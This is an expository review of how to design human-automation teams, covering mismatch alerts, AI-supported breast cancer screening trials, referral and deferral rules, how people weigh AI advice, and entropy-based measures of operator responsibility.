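In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) counted how often people changed their answers after a mismatch alert. Forty-four students and employees at a Canadian university played pilots approaching bad weather. In each case they chose whether to stay on course, fly around the weather on either side or fly over it, considering the distance from the storm and the fuel each option would use. Cognitive Shadow learned a separate model of each person from 150 cases, then issued alerts during 20 new ones.

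The experiment mainly tested a new training method. After choosing the best option in a case, participants picked the second-best and changed one of its features, such as fuel consumption, until they preferred it. These altered cases should help the model learn where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. For half of the participants, the last 20 training cases were altered, while the control group's 150 cases were all ordinary.

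| Group | Model matched the first choice | Model matched the final choice | Share of alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases only | 71.8% | 85.9% | About 50% |
| With altered cases | 58.9% | 72.3% | About 33% |

The last column follows from the other two, because participants received an alert only when their first choice differed from the prediction. In the control group, the model's prediction differed from 28.2% of first choices, and participants changed about half of those to match it. The altered cases did not improve the models on average. They helped more when participants had made only small changes, which kept the case close to the tipping point. These participants also rejected fewer alerts.

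The rise from 72% to 86% does not necessarily mean that decisions improved. The researchers had told participants to decide for themselves how much each factor mattered, within a few safety rules, so most cases had no correct answer. A person who switched after an alert may have noticed a slip, been indifferent between two routes and given way, or assumed that the computer knew better.

Many of the alerts must also have come from faults in the model. A person who contradicts their own priorities in more than a quarter of cases would be very erratic, and a model trained on 150 decisions between four options is unlikely to be exact. Researchers could separate the explanations by showing participants the same cases again some days later without alerts. Those who had corrected a slip should choose the new option again, while those who had given in to the alert should often go back to their first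 choice.

### A safety net in breast screening

Radiologists have used a mismatch alert on a much larger scale, with an AI system trained to find cancer. In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either finds them suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used viewing software with AI support.

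The software has a feature called the safety net. The radiologist reads the mammograms first. If the radiologist judges them unsuspicious but the AI rates them highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist must then review the decision and accept or reject the suggestion. The table shows what happened in the AI group.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous row |
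|---|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of the AI group |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a high yield for a disease found in about six of every 1,000 women in the study. The radiologists did not accept alerts automatically. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations in the safety net, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI did not classify. So they did reconsider judgments they had already made, perhaps partly because alerts were rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of examinations.

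A second radiologist may well have caught some of the 204 cancers that, according to Eisemann and colleagues, would otherwise have been missed. For 152,970 women, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software, and the other could have sent the case to the conference without it. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, an earlier simulation of the same approach, found that the safety net caught cancers that the first radiologist had missed and the second had detected. The 204 cases are therefore cancers that one radiologist passed over and then reconsidered, and it is unknown how many of them the programme would otherwise have missed.

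The comparison with women screened without AI is a better guide to the overall benefit. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. The software also tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal" in the case list before anyone opened them. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations with the AI software and switched to their usual program for the rest, so the group without AI contained more of the difficult cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Their new method gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally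 likely to be read with or without AI. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4 per 1,000).

The results held up under several other methods of analysis, and a placebo test showed almost no effect where none was expected. But because the study did not use random assignment, its findings depend on the researchers having correctly identified what drove the radiologists' choices. Vara, which sells the software, also took part in the research.

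Even a perfect comparison of this kind could not separate the effect of the safety net from that of the "normal" tags, which are recommendations, because the radiologists with AI had both. It also could not show whether an alert after the reading works better than marks on the image from the start, because the other group in PRAIM had no AI at all.

Some of the extra cancers may also have been harmless. Of the 204 cancers found after an alert, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some women never would. Among all cancers in the AI group, the share was 20%. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to show how many of those women had cancer.

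### When both parties are wrong

The alerts that radiologists rejected are at least on record. When neither the radiologist nor the AI considers a cancer suspicious, there is no alert, and the record of the examination looks the same as a healthy woman's.

Such cases are common. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a different system, made by Google, on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54% of cancers overall but only 25% of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. If its errors were unrelated to the radiologists', it should have done about as well on the cancers they missed. Some of these tumours were probably invisible or absent at screening, so no reader could have found them on those images. An alert based on that AI would have stayed off for three out of four interval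 cancers.

Some studies exclude these shared misses by design. The simulation behind PRAIM included only cancers that screening had found, so at least one radiologist had been suspicious of each. It could measure how often the AI caught a tumour that one radiologist had missed and a colleague had seen, but not how often it caught a tumour that every radiologist had missed.

The naval example shows how overlapping errors change what the operator can infer from an unchanged screen. The second row uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the operator's evidence and the automation's, as did the earlier calculation of what a second judge can add.

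| Errors | Contacts with an alert, per 100 | Contacts without an alert, per 100 | Wrong classes among those without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 31 | 69 | 3.6 (5%) |
| Overlapping | 23 | 77 | 8.0 (10%) |

When errors overlap, the operator sees fewer alerts, and contacts without an alert are twice as likely to be misclassified. Alerts could fall because the operator is getting better or because the operator and the automation are making more of the same mistakes, and to the operator both look like improvement. The second is especially likely with Cognitive Shadow, which updates its model from the operator's decisions and so learns any bad habit the operator picks up.

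An unchanged screen can also mean that the automation has not classified the case, rather than that it agrees. In PRAIM, the safety net responded only to the 1.5% of examinations that the AI rated most suspicious, while about 59% of those in the AI group carried the "normal" tag. The AI did not classify most of the rest. A radiologist who judged one of these unsuspicious and saw no alert learned only that the AI's rating was below a high threshold. On a ship, the screen would also stay unchanged if the classifier lost its radar signal.

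A small status line that distinguishes "same class", "no verdict" and "not running" can address the last two problems with little added distraction. Shared errors are harder to address, because seeing "same class" would only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer. Finding them takes evidence that neither the operator nor the automation has used, such as data from a different sensor or a later check on what the contact was.

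Checking a random sample of agreed contacts would work if hostile and harmless contacts were both common. But if 1 contact in 100 is hostile and errors are independent, only about 1 in 1,800 of the contacts that both parties call harmless is an attacker, so a crew could check hundreds without finding one. Exercises with contacts of known identity are more practical. The table implies that, of 100 staged attacks, about four will get past both parties if their errors are independent and about eight if their errors overlap, although the crew would need several such exercises to tell those two figures apart reliably.

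## When should the automation classify cases alone?

An operator judges every contact under every design except delegation, and a ship that tracks hundreds of contacts may not have enough people for that. Delegation can also be partial, with the automation classifying some contacts alone and referring the rest to an operator. The designer then needs a rule for which ones to refer.

### When is a referral worth the operator's time?

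As a basic rule, the automation should refer a contact to the operator if the operator's judgement would reduce the expected loss from error by more than the operator's time is worth, and otherwise classify it alone.

In this example with invented numbers, the penalty is 40 units for missing an attacker, 10 for a false alarm, and 1 per contact for the operator's time. Without the automation's output, the operator recognises 90% of attackers and calls 10% of harmless contacts hostile.

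Let p be the automation's estimate of the probability that a contact is hostile. Labelling the contact "not hostile" has an expected cost of 40p, and labelling it "hostile" has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The automation uses the label with the lower expected cost, which is "hostile" when p exceeds 0.2. The operator's expected error cost is 40 × 0.1 × p + 10 × 0.1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 3p.

| Contact | p | Automation's class | Automation's expected error cost | Operator's expected error cost | Saving from referral | Refer? |
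|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | Not hostile | 0.80 | 1.06 | −0.26 | No |
| B | 0.15 | Not hostile | 6.00 | 1.45 | 4.55 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | Hostile | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Yes |
| D | 0.90 | Hostile | 1.00 | 3.70 | −2.70 | No |

With these costs, the automation should refer contacts with a p between about 0.05 and 0.62. Referring contact B saves more than referring contact C, although the automation is less certain about C, because a wrong "not hostile" is so harmful that even a 15% chance of an attack justifies a second judgement. A designer who referred the contacts with p closest to 50% would therefore often choose the wrong ones.

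Referring contact D to the operator would do harm, because the operator misses one attacker in ten and the automation already gives a fairly high probability that D is an attacker.

### When each referral makes the operator less accurate

The example treats the operator's accuracy as fixed. In practice, an operator with fifteen contacts to classify in two minutes will do worse than one with six, so each referral also affects the operator's accuracy on the other contacts in the queue. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) worked out the best policy for this situation in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*.

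In their model, the automation examines a batch of contacts, classifies some and refers the others to an operator, who judges them afresh. The operator doesn't see the automation's evidence, and the operator's answer is final. The operator's hit rate and false alarm rate depend on w, the number of contacts referred. Each contact has a referral index:

R(p, w) = (expected cost if the automation decides) − (expected cost if the operator decides, with w contacts to judge)

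The operator's side of the formula includes any cost of time. If the number of contacts to refer, w, is fixed, the best policy is to refer the w contacts with the highest indices. The team's total cost equals the cost of letting the automation decide everything, minus the indices of the referred contacts, so referring the contacts with the largest indices reduces the total most.

The software chooses w by repeating this ranking for every number of contacts the operator could handle and picking the number with the largest total saving. It recalculates the indices each time because the operator's accuracy changes with w. Suppose, with invented figures, that referring six contacts saves 3 units each. Referring three more would save 1 unit each, but the extra work would reduce the saving on the first six by 0.6 units each. The operator should then get only six, because the three extra contacts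 would save 3 units but lose 3.6 on the others.

Kaza and colleagues tested the policy with a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on contacts to see their speed, altitude, origin and other features, then followed a printed decision tree to classify them as hostile or non-hostile. Someone who followed the tree correctly would correctly identify 87% of hostile contacts and misclassify 4.6% of non-hostile ones.

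A preliminary experiment measured how accuracy fell with workload. Participants completed 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts, and the software labelled any unclassified contacts at random. A simple model assumed that people take 12 seconds per contact, so they classify up to ten by the tree and the rest are labelled at random. It came within 10 percentage points of the results. At 15 contacts, the model gives a hit rate of about 75% and a false alarm rate of about 20%. Much of the decline may therefore have come from contacts that participants never reached.

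In the main experiment, the automation used a cruder tree, with a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 18%. The penalty was 12 units for a miss and 8 for a false alarm, with no penalty for using the operator's time. The researchers compared the optimal policy with a "blind" one, which also took account of the operator's and the automation's average accuracy but picked the contacts to refer at random. The blind policy referred seven contacts out of each batch of 30, and the optimal policy rarely referred more than nine.

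Fourteen participants provided usable data, and the optimal policy produced significantly lower costs (t = 25.61, p < 0.001). The large t value indicates that the advantage was consistent across participants, but not how large it was. In computer simulations with different assumptions, the optimal policy had costs at least 15% lower than the blind policy. A version that always referred the same number of contacts, but still chose them by their indices, did almost as well. In the simulations, choosing the right contacts seems to have mattered more than adjusting the operator's workload from batch to batch.

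Random referral is a weak baseline, however. The experiment did not compare the optimal policy with a recommendation, a mismatch alert or a simple rule that refers contacts near the automation's decision threshold. Kaza and colleagues also discarded data from participants who completed less than 55% of the contacts, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the preliminary experiment. The measured accuracy therefore probably overstates how accurate operators are when they struggle with the pace. The automation's probabilities came from the same simulation that generated the contacts, so they were more trustworthy than a classifier's probabilities would be at sea.

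### Training the classifier around the operator

Kaza and colleagues started with a finished classifier and added a referral rule. In learning to defer, the designer trains the classifier and the rule together. Suppose operators are good at recognising fishing boats from their movements but poor at telling two types of aircraft apart. Training can then focus the classifier on the aircraft, even if it becomes slightly worse at fishing boats, because it will refer those to the operators anyway.

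For each training case, the software calculates

cost = (1 − r) × Eₐ + r × (Eₕ + c),

where r is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't, Eₐ is the cost of the classifier's error, Eₕ is the cost of the operator's error, and c is the cost of the operator's time. Training adjusts the classifier and the referral rule to make the total as small as possible. A classifier trained in the usual way minimises only its own errors, including errors on cases that it will later refer.

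The method requires knowing what the operator would have answered, so the training data must include the true class of each case and an operator's unaided answer to it, with enough examples of every important kind of case. This is much more data than Kaza and colleagues' policy requires, which is only the operator's hit and false alarm rates at each workload. Confirmed attackers are scarce. Operators also differ, so a model trained on one crew's answers may work poorly for another crew.

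Once the system is in use, operators handle only the cases it refers to them. The designer then stops learning how they would have handled the rest, unless the automation occasionally refers a case it would normally classify alone.

Finding the operator's strengths is also difficult. There are too many possible groups of cases to search them all, and too few cases in each. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers a method for identifying groups in which human judgement is likely to improve on an algorithm's prediction. The paper applies the method to eight leading chest X-ray classifiers, using 500 images from outside their training data. The radiologists in the study saw only the X-rays, so their contribution is a lower limit on what they could add in a hospital, where they would also know the patient's history.

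### Why assistance can be worse than either party alone

Referral rules that hide the automation's output from operators on the cases they judge make sense only if operators use that output badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

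The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions did not improve their average performance, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards them. Giving the radiologists the clinical history did improve it. AI assistance helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but reduced performance when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

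Agarwal and colleagues fitted models of how people combine evidence and found that radiologists made two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the predictions and their own information as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Treating a person's and an AI's judgements as independent counts some of the evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before the X-ray is read, and a shadow on it leads the radiologist to odds of 4 to 1 in favour of disease. The AI also gives 4 to 1. If the two judgements were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both depend entirely on the same shadow, the odds remain 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

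The distinction matters for design because double counting can leave a radiologist worse off with the AI than without it, while automation neglect alone should not. In the paper's theoretical analysis, people who give good advice too little weight still gain something from it.

The researchers then calculated how best to use the AI and the radiologists, accounting for diagnostic quality and the cost of the radiologists' time. For each AI prediction, the system could let the AI decide, send the case to a radiologist without the prediction, or send it to a radiologist with the prediction. For most patients, the best choice was the AI alone or the radiologist alone. Showing radiologists the prediction was rarely best, but it would have been best for many more patients if radiologists had combined the information correctly. Training radiologists to do so could therefore change the recommended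 design.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI advice, also found automation neglect, so the effect does not seem to be limited to this experiment.

### What to automate and what to disclose

Testing every possible referral rule in a separate experiment would be too expensive. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) instead measures V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see that the AI assigns probability x to "true". If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the answer it considers more likely is correct with probability max(x, 1 − x). The system should automate a case when this probability is higher than V(x).

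For example, suppose an AI is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. If people who see that confidence level classify only 90% of the same cases correctly, the AI should decide alone. If its confidence is 55% and people are right 70% of the time, people should decide.

The researchers tried this with online participants who judged whether factual statements were true. They estimated V(x) and used it to choose designs, then tested five of them in a second stage. Each design's predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of its measured accuracy.

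The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and referred the rest to people, showing them the AI's probability. Hiding the probability on the referred cases made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing whether the AI or a person classified each case. This fits the radiology experiment. Showing people an uncertain prediction helps them little, and when the AI is confident, it is better to let it classify the case alone.

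The result was different when a person had to make every decision, as law or policy may require. Participants did significantly better when they saw the AI's probability than when they didn't. Showing confidence at three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as showing the exact probability. The automation's output can therefore still be useful when a designer can't let it classify cases alone.

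The two studies reached different conclusions about why people underuse AI. In the fact-checking experiment, participants gave about the right weight to the AI but were overconfident in their own judgement. Showing operators their own record of errors might therefore help more than giving them further evidence that the automation is good.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model used in the fact-checking experiment, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design would still refer a substantial share of statements to people, though much smaller than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than automating everything. They calculated this from the earlier participants' behaviour and did not run a new experiment. The estimate is also for people without special training or private information, unlike a radiologist who has a patient's history.

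### A trial that delegated the workload

People can also let the automation set how much human attention a case receives. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this on 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Unlike PRAIM, it assigned women at random to screening with or without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found.

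In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were instructed to reveal the marks only at the end of their own reading.

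The procedure therefore combined several of these designs. The AI determined how many radiologists would read each examination, its score could influence them before they judged, and they could compare its marks with their own findings. The researchers hoped the score would lead radiologists to raise their criterion for low-risk women and lower it for high-risk women. But at least one radiologist read every examination, and radiologists decided whom to recall.

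*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The table combines the two reports.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
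| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) than radiologists without it, with 44% fewer readings. The difference in recalls was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI.

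The trial found that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit it was designed to test. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish a reduction. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, or 11 fewer, whereas screening found 76 more cancers with AI. Some of those 76 cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness (overdiagnosis). *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

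MASAI is strong evidence for letting an AI system allocate readings, at least in a similar programme, but not for removing the radiologist. The AI flagged about 1.2% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9%. Recalling every flagged woman automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that radiologists made across the trial's AI group.

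The trial also can't show which part of the procedure led to the extra cancers being found, because it tested the risk scores, the marks and the second reading of high-risk examinations together. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have improved as they got used to the AI and learned how its flagged cases turned out.

### Gatekeeper or second opinion?

Some medical systems classify patients without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial of one for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. By the same measures as in MASAI, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7% among 900 people with diabetes.

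An automated test that misses about one case in eight could still find more cases than specialists do, because many patients never see a specialist. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) reports that fewer than 15% of Americans with diabetes have the recommended annual eye examination. If patients with eye disease were no more likely than others to attend, even a perfect specialist would find fewer than 150 of every 1,000 of them. The automated test could find about 870 if everyone took it.

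When AI acts as a gatekeeper, it assesses the patient first and determines whether a specialist is needed. A case usually ends with a negative result, so the AI classifies only the negative cases on its own. When AI gives a second opinion, the specialist judges first and the classification is comparative.

An invented example shows how the consequences of errors affect the choice. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The AI detects 90% of them and the specialist detects 80%. Each wrongly diagnoses 10% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. With the gatekeeper, patients receive treatment only if both diagnose the disease. With the second opinion in its most cautious form, patients receive treatment if either does.

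| Arrangement | Missed diagnoses | Unnecessary treatments | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a missed diagnosis costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 20 | 90 | 110 | 290 |
| AI as gatekeeper | 28 | 9 | 37 | 289 |
| AI as second opinion | 2 | 171 | 173 | 191 |

The gatekeeper is better unless a missed diagnosis is more than about six times as bad as unnecessary treatment, in which case the second opinion is better. Counting the specialist's time, which the table leaves out, would favour the gatekeeper because it sends the specialist only 180 of the 1,000 patients.

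Dai and Singh's model is more realistic in one respect, because it allows the first diagnosis to anchor the final one. The specialist neither automatically rejects nor automatically accepts a contradictory answer. A gatekeeper therefore doesn't always increase missed diagnoses, since a correct positive result from the AI can lead a specialist to diagnose a disease they would have missed. In the model, a gatekeeper is generally better for low-risk patients and a second opinion is generally better for high-risk ones. For some patients at intermediate risk, using no AI is best, because anchoring can cancel the value of the extra information when the diagnosis is most uncertain.

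Dai and Singh applied the model to data from glaucoma patients. When missed diagnoses were costly and specialists often missed the disease, using a highly sensitive AI as a second opinion lowered expected costs by about 23% to 46% compared with using it as a gatekeeper. When missed diagnoses and false positives were equally costly, the gatekeeper lowered expected costs by 23% to 45% compared with the second opinion. When specialists were highly sensitive, using AI for every patient could make results worse.

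These figures depend on the assumed form of anchoring. Experiments on the order of judgements have found anchoring of different strengths, and sometimes hardly any effect on accuracy. The advice to avoid AI for intermediate-risk patients is therefore the least certain part of the model. The effect of relative costs is more robust, since it appears even in the simple example without anchoring.

### Confident errors and changed conditions

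All these rules depend on the automation's estimate of its own uncertainty. If an attacker imitates a fishing boat well enough to receive a p of 0.02, the automation will settle the case as it did contact A, without an operator examining it. The system may therefore be least likely to refer the cases in which human judgement would be most valuable.

Breast screening gives an idea of how often this might happen. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past mammograms from Norway. Only about 45% of interval cancers received the AI's highest risk score at the preceding screening. In a scheme like MASAI's, one person instead of two would have read the mammograms of the other 55%. If the AI had handled all the lower scores alone, nobody would have read them. Some of those cancers, though, were probably not yet visible to anyone.

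The automation's probabilities can also go out of date. Suppose an opponent changes tactics, and one in ten contacts that receive a p of 0.02 is now hostile. With the costs from the first example, the automation's "not hostile" label has a true expected cost of 4 per contact, not 0.8. The operator's would be 1.3, so referral would be worthwhile, but the rule still uses the old estimate of 0.8 and doesn't refer the contact. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use in hospitals that performed poorly when researchers tested it on outside data. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would have assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

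Improving the software can change how well a referral rule works. In the Norwegian comparison, the older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5%. A hospital that installs the new version but keeps the old thresholds may unintentionally change both its workload and its errors.

Operators' reliance on automation also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right or become less careful in checking it, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate. Either way, measurements from the first months would poorly reflect how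 the same radiologists worked later. Individuals also differed, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others accepting nearly all of them.

### The cases left for the operator

Delegation also changes the operator's job, because the automation classifies the clear cases and leaves the difficult ones to the operator. An operator's accuracy rate on ordinary contacts may then overestimate their accuracy on these cases, especially if the features that confuse the automation also confuse people.

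Suppose the operator in the first example gets 90% of ordinary contacts right but only 75% of referred ones, whether hostile or harmless. Referring contact B would still reduce the expected error cost by 2.4 units, which is more than the cost of the operator's time. But referring contact C would do harm, because the operator's expected error cost would rise to 6.25, compared with 5 for the automation. Kaza and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing contacts of similar complexity for their participants, but a warship's crew can't choose its contacts.

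The proportion of targets changes too. If 1 contact in 100 is hostile overall, perhaps 1 in 10 is hostile among those the automation refers. This could reduce the misses that occur when targets are rare, if operators shift their criterion far enough. Telling operators how common targets are among the referred contacts might help, much as radiologists in MASAI saw risk scores for the examinations they read.

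Operators may also work differently once they know that the automation has taken the easy cases. Agarwal and colleagues argue that earlier research on referral neglected such changes in belief and effort. In their experiment, accurate AI information reduced participants' effort but had little effect on the quality of their judgement. Over months, lost practice could matter more. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become bowel cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have caused the decline. The AI had also assisted the doctors rather than replaced them.

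A designer should measure operators on the kinds of cases that the automation will refer to them, at the workload they will face. Sending operators some of the cases that the automation normally classifies alone would take time, but it would help preserve the skills they need if the automation stops. It would also provide fresh data on how they handle those cases.

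## How much responsibility does each design leave to the operator?

An operator who judges only the contacts that the automation refers makes few decisions, but makes them alone. An operator who sees a recommendation for every contact makes many more decisions, but may add very little to any of them. The number of decisions an operator makes is therefore a poor measure of their causal responsibility.

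Allen and Kessel, writing in 2002 about submarine and mine hunting, proposed matching each detector's responsibility to its ability, whether the detector is a person or a machine. They thought that alarms wholly subordinate to the operator had become an annoyance. The earlier example with rare attackers suggests why. Only about 5% of the "hostile" labels in that example are right, and an operator who still has to judge every contact must deal with the alarms as well. Allen and Kessel argued from detection theory and experience, without a controlled comparison of designs. To apply their principle, a designer needs a way to measure responsibility.

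### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure based on entropy. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before it is known, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If an outcome has probability p and the only alternative has probability 1 − p, the entropy is

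h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when p is 50%, about 0.81 when p is 75%, about 0.08 when p is 99%, and 0 when the outcome is certain.

Suppose that an observer tries to guess the operator's answers. If the operator calls half of all contacts hostile, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about each answer. The observer then learns the automation's class. If the operator always follows it, no uncertainty remains. If the operator's answers have no connection with it, the observer is as uncertain as before. The measure is the share of the uncertainty that remains:

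responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's action, Y is the automation's class, H(X) is the entropy of the action, and H(X|Y) is its average entropy once Y is known. The result is 0 when the automation's class completely determines the action and 1 when the two are independent.

This short form applies when the automation contributes only a class and the operator's answer takes effect. In the general version, X is the action that the whole system carries out, and Y is everything the automation contributes, including its data and analysis.

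Douer and Meyer calculate responsibility before anyone has used a system. As in the earlier calculation for a yes/no aid, they assume an ideal operator whose errors are independent of the automation's. Their model applies the same set of penalties for misses and false alarms to both the operator and the automation. It also assumes that behaviour is stable over time, with no learning or fatigue, and ignores how long a decision takes.

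### The naval example

In the naval example, half of the contacts are hostile, the operator's d′ (sensitivity) is 1.5 and the automation's is 2.0. An operator who makes ideal use of the yes/no label gives the same answer as the automation on 91.7% of contacts. The operator calls half of the contacts hostile, so H(X) is 1. Once the label is known, the remaining entropy is h(0.917), or 0.41. Because H(X) is 1, the operator's responsibility is also 0.41.

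The operator overrules the label on only about 8 of every 100 contacts, so the 41% is not the share of contacts the operator decides. The measure is much higher than 8% because an observer who knows the label still can't tell which contacts the operator will overrule.

The next table keeps the operator the same and improves the automation.

| Automation's d′ | Automation alone, correct | Operator agrees with it | Operator's responsibility | Team, correct |
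|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69% | 75% | 0.81 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 85% | 0.62 | 84% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 92% | 0.41 | 87% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 96% | 0.24 | 91% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 98% | 0.12 | 94% |

In the last row, the operator still examines every contact and has the final word, but chooses a different class from the automation's for only about one contact in 60. Upgrading the classifier has removed most of the operator's responsibility without changing the procedure or the job description. Douer and Meyer prove that, under their assumptions, responsibility generally falls as the automation becomes more sensitive and rises as the operator becomes more sensitive.

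The operator's responsibility can also depend on how common hostile contacts are, even with the same operator and automation. In the earlier case where only 1 contact in 100 is hostile but a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal criteria stay the same. But the operator rejects about a third of the "hostile" labels, because most of them are on harmless contacts, and responsibility rises to about 0.57.

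### From delegation to informational support

Under full delegation, the automation determines the class and the operator's responsibility is 0. Under partial delegation, responsibility is an average across contacts and may not describe any single one. Suppose the automation classifies 70 of every 100 contacts and refers the other 30 to the operator without a label. If nothing in the automation's data predicts the operator's answers to those 30, and the system's final classifications are split evenly between the classes, responsibility is 0.30. But the operator is fully responsible for the 30 referred contacts and not at all for the other 70, so a designer should report the two groups separately.

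In the naval example, recommendation, comparative classification and the mismatch alert all give a responsibility value of 0.41 if the operator uses the label ideally. The value depends on which final answers go with which labels. An ideal operator would reach the same final answers in all three designs, treating an unchanged screen as agreement when using the mismatch alert. Real operators may not, so any difference in responsibility between these designs has to come from how people behave.

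Informational support does not necessarily leave the operator fully responsible, even though it gives the operator no class to copy. The general version of the model counts the automation's cues as part of the automation's contribution, regardless of who enters the class. An operator who calls a contact hostile whenever four of six cues point that way scores 0, because an observer could predict the operator's classifications from the cues. The operator would score higher by noticing that two of the cues describe the same turn and discounting one.

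Douer and Meyer reach a similar conclusion about weapons that can select their own targets. In the arrangement often called "human in the loop", the weapon fires only if an operator authorises it. In "human on the loop", it fires unless the operator aborts. The responsibility measure is the same for both if the operator has the same information and makes the same choices. This result depends on ignoring time. An operator with forty contacts on the screen may not have time to veto an attack that they would never have authorised.

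A persuasive example shows the limits of formally requiring human involvement. An operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. The rules require a human decision and this operator authorises every shot, but has no responsibility in the model's sense.

### What participants did and what they felt

Real operators seldom use an aid ideally, so the calculated values could be far from what happens in practice. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared three quantities. Theoretical responsibility is the model's prediction for an ideal operator. Measured responsibility is calculated with the same formula from the answers people gave. Subjective responsibility is how people rated their own contribution.

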